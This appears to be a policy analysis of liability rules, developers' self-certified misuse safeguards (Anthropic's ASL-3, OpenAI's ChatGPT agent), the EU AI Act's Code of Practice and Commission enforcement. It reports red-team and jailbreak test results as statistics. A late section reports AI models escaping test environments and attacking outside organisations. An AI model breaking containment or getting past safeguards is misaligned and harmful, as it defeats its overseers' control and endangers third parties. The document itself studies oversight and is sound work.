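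*The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that a developer with weak safeguards shouldn't be able to defend itself by blaming the user who jailbroke them, and that this defence should apply only to sophisticated jailbreaks. This seems sensible, although it again raises the question of how strong the safeguards should have been. The original RAISE Act had a more detailed rule, which would have attributed an attacker's harm to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the attacker's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of them, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. A developer might have used the word "probable" to argue that the rule didn't cover an attack that was foreseeable but had only a 1% chance of happening.

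Some critics doubt that courts have the expertise to do any of this. Ball notes that judges and juries have awarded very different sums for similar harms, and he opposes holding developers liable in negligence for their customers' misuse. Courts do handle technical disputes in medicine and engineering by hearing experts from each side. They can also order a company to hand over internal documents that an outside reviewer might never see. Expert witnesses would help a good deal in deciding whether a filter was badly built, but less in estimating the yearly chance of an attack, which the experts don't know either.

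Ramakrishnan proposes letting a jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone if the model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide. Plaintiffs would not need expert evidence about how the developer built the model, which would make some cases cheaper and easier to bring. It is less clear how this would apply to a model that answers a dangerous question only after a skilled attacker has spent weeks breaking its safeguards, since some attacks can succeed even when the developer has taken reasonable care.

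Another option is strict liability, under which whoever carries on an unusually dangerous activity pays for the harm it causes, however many precautions they took. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. A developer that expected to pay for every attack would buy the $20 million safeguard whenever it thought this would save more than that in damages. The developer, rather than the court, would have to estimate the probability of an attack, and it has better information.

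This is an attractive answer to the measurement problem, but the developer would still decide which safeguards were worth having, and its limited ability to pay would still distort that decision. Ramakrishnan adds that a general rule of strict liability for misuse would cover too much. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Making the developer pay for that theft seems wrong and could discourage companies from offering a useful tutor.

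Finally, opponents say that words like "reasonable" are too vague to follow. When RAISE passed, the AI Alliance Association said that developers couldn't foresee every harmful use of their products and that companies would probably withhold advanced models from New York, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The point about foresight is a weak objection to negligence, which covers only foreseeable harms. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* also pointed out that developers already had a duty of reasonable care under ordinary tort law, so the bill clarified an existing duty. The vagueness objection is stronger when it concerns how much care is enough. A developer could read both bills and still not know whether a filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests is adequate.

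Scholars who take these problems seriously still disagree about what courts should do. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) treats tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives, while Weil would give it a leading role. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article defends negligence as the best foundation for liability, but concludes that the country urgently needs regulation in advance, with government bodies or neutral experts checking how developers investigate and reduce risks. That seems the better view for catastrophic misuse, where the harm may be too large to compensate and courts may never see enough cases to develop a standard.

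### Shields for developers that follow a protocol

Some proposals would take much of this question away from the courts. Under Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer would not be liable for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report summarising its risk assessments. The bill defines critical harm much as the original RAISE Act did, as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage.

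Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so SB 3444 would protect a developer that was merely careless. For example, a developer would be negligent under the Hand formula if it never considered a $20 million safeguard that would have prevented $25 million of expected harm. But it would owe nothing under SB 3444 for the resulting catastrophe as long as it had followed its published protocol.

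The bill lists what the protocol must describe, including tests, thresholds and how the developer assesses whether its safeguards work, but requires only a "high-level summary". It sets no minimum for how good the safeguards must be. The developer would therefore choose the standard, and a court would check only whether the developer had kept to it and had avoided recklessness. A developer with an existing protocol could also qualify for protection by agreeing to follow certain EU safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to test its models. The bill does not require the models to pass those tests.

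There is a reasonable argument for some kind of liability shield. It gives developers a reason to publish a protocol and follow it, and it could reduce the incentive to avoid looking for risks, because an honest assessment would create less legal risk for them. But a shield also removes compensation from the victims of the worst accidents, and SB 3444 would not create a separate programme to compensate them. The United States created one for vaccine injuries when it moved those claims out of the ordinary courts. Ball cites estimates that about 85% of the damages in that programme reach the victims, compared with roughly half in ordinary tort cases.

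Ball would require more of developers, who would have to submit to continuing oversight by a private governance body. In return, they would get either a shield against claims over customers' misuse or a rebuttable presumption that they had taken reasonable care. With a rebuttable presumption, a court would assume that the developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise, so an obviously inadequate safeguard could still lead to liability. With a full shield, only the private body's judgement would count, so it matters who pays that body and whether a developer can switch to a more lenient one.

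## How developers certified their own safeguards, from May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which Fortune (2025) described as the first product the company had classified as having a "high" capability for biological risk. These were the first cases in which developers certified their own safeguards at a capability threshold. Each company wrote the standard, then built the safeguards, tested them and declared them adequate.

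### What Anthropic tested before releasing Opus 4

Anthropic explained at the time that its policy required the stronger safeguards unless the company had shown that a model was sufficiently far below a capability threshold. The relevant threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic science or engineering background in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

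Anthropic's previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the capability threshold not to need ASL-3 protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to apply them in advance to its next, most advanced model, Claude Opus 4, whether or not it turned out to need them. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tests for weapons work, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had seen. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out.

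Anthropic's policy required safeguards that made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, and Anthropic had to decide what that meant. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that the company could not set a numerical target because no solid real-world statistics existed for the risk. Anthropic decided instead to identify the most likely routes by which a model could help someone obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and to put "significant obstacles" along those routes. It rejected as disproportionate any stricter reading that would require the safeguards to cover unlikely routes too or to stop every attempt.

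Anthropic had a fair point about the text, since a policy that requires quick repairs evidently allows for some attacks succeeding. But a significant obstacle can still let a persistent attacker through, and Anthropic was choosing between readings of a standard that it had to meet itself.

Anthropic's main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers that checked users' messages and the model's answers in real time. At first they covered only biological weapons. Slower classifiers checked for jailbreaks afterwards, and a bounty programme initially paid up to $26,000 for a jailbreak that worked across the whole topic. To protect the model's weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. One required a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights, and another limited how fast data could leave the company's systems. The security standard did not cover attacks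 by states that specifically targeted Anthropic, or by insiders who could access the systems that process the weights.

The table shows the main tests of the classifiers.

| Test | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A public contest to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons | Of 339 people who got past the first question, four got all eight answers, after 50 hours on average | Contestants attacked an earlier system |
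| Known jailbreaks applied to 25 harmful biology questions, making 10,000 prompts | The classifiers blocked 99.7% | New jailbreaks may work better |
| Successful attacks saved from an earlier bounty programme | The classifiers blocked 98.3%, against 93.1% for an earlier version | The attackers had not been able to adapt to the new version |
| Retraining on older attacks, then testing on later ones | Successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53% | On one set of biology questions, false alarms rose from 17.9% to 21.5% |

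The contest is the most impressive of these because people can adapt, unlike a fixed list of prompts. But it is also the least like the released product. The contestants asked about chemical weapons, while the released classifiers covered biological ones. The released classifiers were also smaller and had a lower target for false alarms, and Anthropic conceded that they might be less robust than the results implied.

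Anthropic also ran a small trial to test how much a jailbreak helps a novice. It asked 24 people with science backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to acquire a virus. Eight used only the internet, eight used a model with no safeguards, and eight used a protected model with a jailbreak that an expert had written. The people with the jailbreak did no better than those with only the internet, even though they had an extra day because of technical problems. The people with the unprotected model did significantly better than both other groups. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Anthropic also warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would degrade the model as much.

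### Anthropic's forecast of one day in five to ten

To conclude from these results that its safeguards were sufficient, Anthropic listed seven ways an attacker might get sustained help. It worried most about publicly known jailbreaks that work on nearly every question and leave the model's abilities mostly intact. It considered the other routes unlikely, including black-market jailbreaks, stolen weights and abuse of the exemptions it gives to trusted customers. It forecast that jailbreaks of the most worrying kind would be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

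This was the closest Anthropic came to measuring the residual risk, and publishing it was useful because later events could contradict it. But Anthropic did not use it to estimate the probability of an attack or explain why one day in five was rare enough. Suppose an attacker needs 30 days of help, spread over a long project, and finds every jailbreak as it appears. If a jailbreak is available one day in five, the attacker gets those 30 days within 150 days, and if one day in ten, within 300. A patient attacker could still finish the project, though the safeguards make it slower and more likely to attract attention.

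The forecast is also less reassuring if a novice could get everything useful in one afternoon. Anthropic still assumed in its February 2026 report that this would take weeks or months.

In a footnote, Anthropic said it would treat any period when its output classifiers were down and harmful queries got answers as worse than a period with a universal jailbreak. It expected such periods to be rare, but the eleven months of unfiltered contractor traffic began that same month. The Next Web reports that contractors generated about 133 million exchanges during those months. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even an attacker with basic skills. The unfiltered access was still less dangerous than a public jailbreak because only contractors had it.

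The published report does not name anyone who approved it. The policy gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The report makes the officer responsible for investigating, within 30 days, any change that could seriously weaken its argument.

Anthropic published a redacted version that left out the details of its threat models and its account of how the safeguards work on other companies' systems. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because a list of the most promising routes to a weapon would help an attacker. But the argument depends on Anthropic having chosen the right routes to block, and the public can't check whether it did.

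### What OpenAI found sufficient for ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI said its Safety Advisory Group had found that the company's earlier reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did not reach the High threshold. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) described OpenAI's previous models as already "on the cusp" of it. The new agent was only a little more capable, and OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice. But small improvements can add up to carry a model across a threshold even if no single one looks decisive, so the group recommended treating the agent as High.

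OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to avoid detailed, practical advice on sensitive biology. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checked whether each answer was safe to show. OpenAI also scanned for users who kept asking for dangerous material, so that it could ban them or, in extreme cases, report them to the police.

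The company published error rates for each layer. When red-teamers with relevant doctorates wrote difficult prompts, the model alone responded safely 87.9% of the time. The fast classifier caught 96% of biology content, and the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard test set.

OpenAI did not combine these figures. If the layers failed independently, the two filters together would miss about 19.6% of dangerous answers, and about 2.4% of the difficult prompts would produce a harmful answer that reached the user (12.1% × 19.6%). The layers probably don't fail independently, because a disguised request that gets past the model's refusals may also get past the filters. The figures also come from different test sets, so the true rate could be well above or below 2.4%.

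Sixteen red-teamers then tried to get past the whole system and sent OpenAI 179 sets of conversations. Sixteen of the sets exceeded the company's internal threshold for biological risk. OpenAI says it either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed, but it doesn't say how often it did each. The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked across the whole topic, and OpenAI patched them.

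OpenAI ran its own trial with people who had no background in biosafety. They took one-hour quizzes, with and without the AI agent, about making anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. The average score with the agent was higher for abrin (50.5% against 44.7%) and slightly lower for anthrax (36.9% against 37.8%). OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect and found none, but the trial could have missed a smaller one. If the groups are treated as separate, the published margins of error are consistent with the agent raising abrin scores by as much as 15 points or lowering them by as much as 3.

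The length of the quizzes is a bigger problem. OpenAI expected a real attacker to use the model for weeks or months, and an hour-long quiz can't show what an attacker could achieve in that time. OpenAI called the trial an imperfect proxy for real conditions, but relied on it when judging that users were unlikely to piece together dangerous information bit by bit.

In arguing that its safeguards were sufficient, OpenAI conceded that someone might discover a universal jailbreak after release. It considered this risk "sufficiently minimized" because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, people who looked for them might be banned, and the company expected to find and fix any that became public. It also listed four smaller gaps and gave a short reason for dismissing each. One was that a user might briefly see dangerous text in the agent's visible work before a filter blocked the final answer.

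Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI made the much stronger claim that with these safeguards users "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes it had considered. Its tests could not support that claim, and its concession about unknown jailbreaks is more believable. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not forecast how often a working jailbreak would be available. This makes its finding harder to disprove, because the company could fix each new jailbreak and say the system was working as planned.

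The Safety Advisory Group made the finding after seeing an internal Safeguards Report, which the card summarizes for the public. The card does not name the group's members. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique posted online, also criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it met its own High standard for security, and added that outsiders could hardly have disproved a claim that it did.

### What acting as a precaution leaves open

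Both companies were right to act before they had proof. Proving that a model can help a novice build a weapon may take months, and people could die if the companies wait for proof, while acting too early mostly means blocking some biology questions. Anthropic also wanted to practise. It said its first attempt would "almost certainly not be perfect", which is a good reason to try before the safeguards are essential.

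Precaution does make it harder to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, though. In simple terms,

residual risk = risk without safeguards × share of that risk the safeguards leave

Suppose the safeguards remove 90% of the risk, and the most anyone should accept is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year. If the chance without safeguards is 0.5%, the safeguards reduce it to 0.05%, which is acceptable. If it is 5%, they reduce it to 0.5%, five times the limit. A developer that applies safeguards as a precaution has said that it doesn't know how dangerous its model is. It can show that its safeguards work without knowing whether they are enough.

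A developer can deal with this by assuming the worst plausible abilities when it assesses the safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI partly did this by assuming that an attacker who got sustained help would benefit from it, but neither quantified the benefit.

Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed the threshold can also make weak safeguards look like more than is needed, because nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. Anthropic said it might turn off the ASL-3 measures if it determined that a model did not need them. That is reasonable, but it means the company could later remove safeguards because of its own judgement about the threshold, even if they worked well.

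### How the argument had changed by late 2026

Anthropic has since moved from precaution to a tentative judgment. In August 2026 it was acting as though its models had crossed the threshold for helping people obtain chemical or biological weapons, according to a report carried by Webull. On 1 September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Fable and Mythos are the same model, which Anthropic offers to everyone as Fable, with strong safeguards, and to vetted users as Mythos, with fewer.

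This family of models also provides a rare example of a developer deciding that safeguards were not good enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) recounts that Anthropic at first considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model this capable and let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5 to the public with filters against hacking and sensitive biology. An outsider would want to know how much of the change came from better safeguards and how much from a lower standard.

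In August Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted fewer false alarms and continued to block work with both peaceful and dangerous uses, such as virology. If nearly all the blocks it removed were mistakes, the change reduced safety very little. But Anthropic points out that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and an outsider would need to see a sample of the requests no longer blocked to judge how many were harmless.

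Fable 5.1 was more capable than Fable 5, and Anthropic released it with the same biological safeguards. For hacking, Anthropic cited the new model's greater ability as a reason for "a wider safety margin", and accepted that this would block some harmless work. Anthropic does not explain in the card's summary how wide a margin would be enough.

On the whole, Anthropic's argument has become more explicit. Its February 2026 risk report kept the main lines of the 2025 argument, discussing the availability of universal jailbreaks separately from other kinds of attack. It also assessed novel weapons separately and gave an overall rating for each risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the August report's coverage of both the absolute risk and the risk that Anthropic's own models add.

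OpenAI has changed its argument less. In its July 2026 finding for GPT-5.6, it applied the same test it had used for ChatGPT agent. Google DeepMind's framework does not commit the company to arguing for any particular level of remaining risk.

Developers publish many numbers, but many of these measure what a model can do rather than how well its safeguards work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from Anthropic's November 2026 system card. In one exercise with viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders have never given a plan from these exercises more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of the higher threshold for novel weapons, but called such assessments "a function of vibes" and objected that Anthropic had not explained what score would have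 crossed the threshold.

The same objection applies to the safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company can offer Fable to everyone because the model's biology and cybersecurity safeguards are strong. A launch announcement can't be expected to include a full safety case, but even the long 2025 reports did not state how much remaining risk would have stopped a release.

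Outsiders can check somewhat more than they could in 2025, mostly when a developer gives them access. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. When Mowshowitz wrote about the August report, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of it.

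Other researchers work only from what the companies publish. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, without evaluating the models. Such a study can find a missing number or an unsupported claim, but it could not have found the unfiltered contractor traffic, which the public learned about only because Anthropic disclosed it.

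## The EU Code of Practice and review by the European Commission, July 2025 to December 2026

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand much of the evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI left out of their published reports. Through its AI Office, it enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. These rules apply to developers that offer such models in the EU, including American developers.

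The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. *Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the legal text, requires developers to test these models, including by attacking them, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack.

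Safeguards against misuse fall under the duty to assess and mitigate risks. This duty covers risks from a model's development, release and use, but Article 55 does not say how far a developer must reduce them. Cutting the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 4%, for example, would count as mitigation, though hardly anyone would call the result safe.

Until a harmonised standard exists, developers can show compliance by following a code of practice. Following a harmonised standard would give them a presumption of conformity. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) came out on 10 July 2025, after nine months of drafting led by independent experts appointed by the Commission. The experts assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

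The Code is voluntary. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a developer identifies and analyses the systemic risks from a model, then decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process. The developer must complete this process before releasing the model. Every assessment has to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

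### How a developer decides that a risk is acceptable

Commitment 4 of the Code, which deals with sufficiency, requires the developer to write acceptance criteria, the conditions under which it will accept a risk. For the four risks that every assessment covers, the criteria must include tiers based on what a model can do, much like the capability thresholds in existing frameworks. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The developer must then explain how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this method ensures that both are acceptable.

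In biology, for example, a developer might have one tier for models that help a novice make a known weapon and a higher tier for models that help experts invent a new weapon. Its framework would outline the safeguards each tier requires.

When the developer applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, tests that missed some of its abilities, and safeguards that someone gets around or switches off. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor traffic showed that this last possibility is realistic.

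Suppose a developer will accept 0.01 expected attacks a year, or one per hundred years, and estimates the risk with safeguards at 0.003. The risk would still be within the limit if the estimate were too low by a factor of three. But if the number of people attempting an attack could be ten times what the developer assumed, the risk could be 0.03. The margin would then be too small, and the developer would need better safeguards even though its best estimate was well below the limit.

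The Code does not require this arithmetic. The margin must be "appropriate", and a developer may express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate". An outsider would struggle to check whether the margin between "moderate" and "acceptable" is large enough.

A developer may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must keep the model off the market, limit its availability or withdraw it, as necessary. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule also covers development and internal use, so a developer might have to stop work on a model it has not released.

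On paper, Commitment 4 is firmer than Anthropic's "strong argument" test, which the company does not promise to meet unilaterally. The commitment has no exception for a developer whose competitors are less careful, although a developer could try to write one into its own criteria.

Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. The more a developer's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer has to test it, which sensibly directs effort to where a failure would do most harm. But the Code defines neither "sufficiently robust" nor "acceptable". Its glossary describes acceptance criteria as the criteria developers use to decide whether risks are acceptable, which leaves the choice with the developer.

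The Code also does not specify who in the company makes the decision. It recommends that a board committee oversee risk and that the executive who monitors risk not also run research or products. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but the committee and the executive would still answer to the same company.

### What developers send to the AI Office

Under the Code, a developer gives the AI Office its full safety framework and a Model Report, which it may redact only if national security law requires it to.

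The Model Report contains a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins. It also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model's full abilities. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more.

The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Anthropic's 2025 forecast of how often jailbreaks would be available could have supplied one such condition, since a much higher rate would have undermined its argument. If a developer has reason to believe that its justification no longer holds, it must update the report. Even without such a reason, it must normally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

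The timing favours the developer, which can deliver the Model Report on the day of release. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can first send a shorter report with its main reasons and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The public gets at most a summary. The AI Office does not have to approve anything, so a release without objections does not mean that anyone outside the company has found the safeguards adequate.

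### Outside evaluators and the exemptions

A developer that follows the Code must normally have independent external evaluators test its model, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators need relevant expertise and good information security, and they must not be financially dependent on the developer or under its control. They should get adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate testing period for most risks. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days, or about 16 business days, before its release.

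The evaluators can't stop a release, even if they think the safeguards are too weak. The developer has to explain whether and how their findings influenced its decision, and provide any reports they have written, subject to confidentiality.

A developer may proceed without external evaluators if it fails to find qualified ones despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then treat the missing tests as an additional source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This stops a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release. But a developer that offers poor terms might also find nobody willing to do the work.

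The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, called the safe reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm, or know of any change in its behaviour or safeguards that would make it materially more dangerous. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could easily qualify, and testing it from scratch would probably be a poor use of scarce evaluators.

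The choice of reference model is the weak point. Any model released before the Code was published can qualify if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. Claude Opus 4 was already on the EU market, so Anthropic could in principle use it as a reference, although Anthropic itself decided that the model's safeguards were sufficient.

Small increases could also add up. If each new model became the reference for the next, ten increases of 2% would raise a capability score by about 22%. A later reference model must have completed the full assessment, but it is unclear from the Code whether a model that skipped external evaluation has done so.

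### Companies that signed and companies that did not

By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

A developer that refuses to sign the Code must still assess and mitigate risk. If it follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard, Article 55 requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The developer can use different methods, but it has no agreed list of steps to point to when showing the Commission that they are adequate.

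Signing the Code does not guarantee that a developer complies with the Act. The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could find that a signatory had completed every step and still done too little to mitigate a risk. The main advantages of signing are a clearer route to compliance and the chance of a smaller fine, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets fines.

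### What the Commission can do about weak safeguards

The duties in Article 55 began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Until then, it depended on companies' cooperation. The Next Web reports that the EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

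The table shows what the Commission can do now and the legal condition for each step.

| Power | Legal trigger |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | The developer must already keep the documents under the Act, or the Commission needs the information to assess compliance |
| Evaluate a model | The information it has obtained is insufficient to assess compliance, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
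| Require safeguards | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The step is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Impose urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market | There is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and initial evidence of an infringement |
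| Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer has, intentionally or negligently, broken the Act, failed to comply with a request for information or a required measure, or denied access for an evaluation |

An investigation into a systemic risk can start with an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. Article 92 also allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

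An evaluation could go much deeper than most outside reviews. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, allows the European Commission to ask for the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging that would reveal how the Commission is testing the model. It could look for failures that the developer had not disclosed, such as a filter that never ran on some of the traffic.

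Read literally, the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand better safeguards only after it has evaluated a model and found serious cause for concern. Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and legal representation, but this clause does not mention Article 55. The Commission does not need to evaluate a model first to fine its developer for breaking Article 55 or, on the Act's wording, to restrict the model.

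A company with €50 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion, whereas New York's amended act has a maximum of $3 million for repeat violations. Article 101 of the AI Act requires the Commission to share its preliminary findings and let the developer respond before it imposes a fine. The implementing regulation gives the developer at least 21 days to respond. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

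The Commission may not have enough people to use these powers. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to a report by Pisonero Hernández. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100 and warned that the Commission would need higher pay and faster hiring to attract good technical staff. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, the commissioner responsible for technology said the EU aimed to have more capacity to evaluate models by 2027.

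### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission's first major cases concern the containment of models during testing, a different kind of safeguard from biological filters. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both incidents raise the question of whether the developers had done enough to contain their models.

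The companies first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. She did not name the companies.

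On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply because both incidents happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that another provision puts this work outside the Act's scope. If the escaped models were still prototypes, their developers may have had no duty under Article 55.

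The Commission could reply that the duty covers earlier testing once a developer releases the model, because Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Both companies signed the Code, which also covers development before release and calls for isolated test environments, but a voluntary code can't extend the scope of the law.

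The Commission has also taken a broad view of internal use. According to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer can place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. This reading would help the Commission if an escaped model was already doing real work inside the company, but less if the company was only testing it.

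The exemption seems strongest for a model that its developer never released or put to use, and weakest for one already on the market during the tests. Whether it applies also matters for biological safeguards, because developers often test dangerous abilities before release with the safeguards removed, when poor containment or weak access controls could do the most damage.

### A reviewer without a fixed limit on risk

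The EU has an external reviewer with strong powers but only part of an external standard for judging whether safeguards are adequate. The Code sets out the steps of the assessment and requires state-of-the-art testing and measurable criteria, but it does not specify how much risk a developer may accept.

In the earlier example of a filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests, the same risk could be acceptable under a limit of 0.01 attacks a year but not under one of 0.001. Two developers with those limits could reach opposite decisions and both follow Commitment 4 correctly.

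The Commission could reject the looser limit, since the developer has to justify its criteria and following the Code does not prove compliance with Article 55. But the Commission would have to explain why 0.01 was too high, and neither the Act nor the Code sets a figure. It needs a "serious and substantiated concern" before requiring safeguards, but that standard describes how strong its evidence must be and does not define how much risk is too much.

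Fast-changing science is a good reason to leave the test methods open, but a weaker reason to leave the limit open, because the number of expected deaths society should accept doesn't depend on the latest model. A public authority seems better placed to set that number than the company selling the model.

The Commission could develop a standard through its decisions, with the Court of Justice correcting its mistakes. But it can also make a developer's offer of new safeguards binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Like the settlements in the American chatbot cases, that could resolve the problem at one company while leaving others unsure how much risk the law allows.

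## Technical standards as an outside measure of adequacy, 2025 to 2026

A technical standard can settle in advance what a regulator would otherwise have to judge case by case. For example, a building law may require a fire door to hold back a fire long enough for people to escape, but an inspector can't judge that by looking at the door. A standard specifies a test in which a laboratory mounts the door in a furnace, heats it at a fixed rate and records how long it holds. If the rules call for 30 minutes, the inspector only has to check the certificate.

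Someone still had to decide that 30 minutes was enough, but they decided it once, before the manufacturer had a door to sell. The EU AI Act allows for this kind of standard for frontier models, but none exists yet.

### From a request to a presumption of conformity

Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission described the process for AI in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft. Outsiders can comment during a public enquiry, and CEN and CENELEC then vote on the draft.

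The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its own request. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The standard gives companies a presumption of conformity only after this publication. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption means public authorities have to disprove compliance. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) points out that companies must still obey the law itself.

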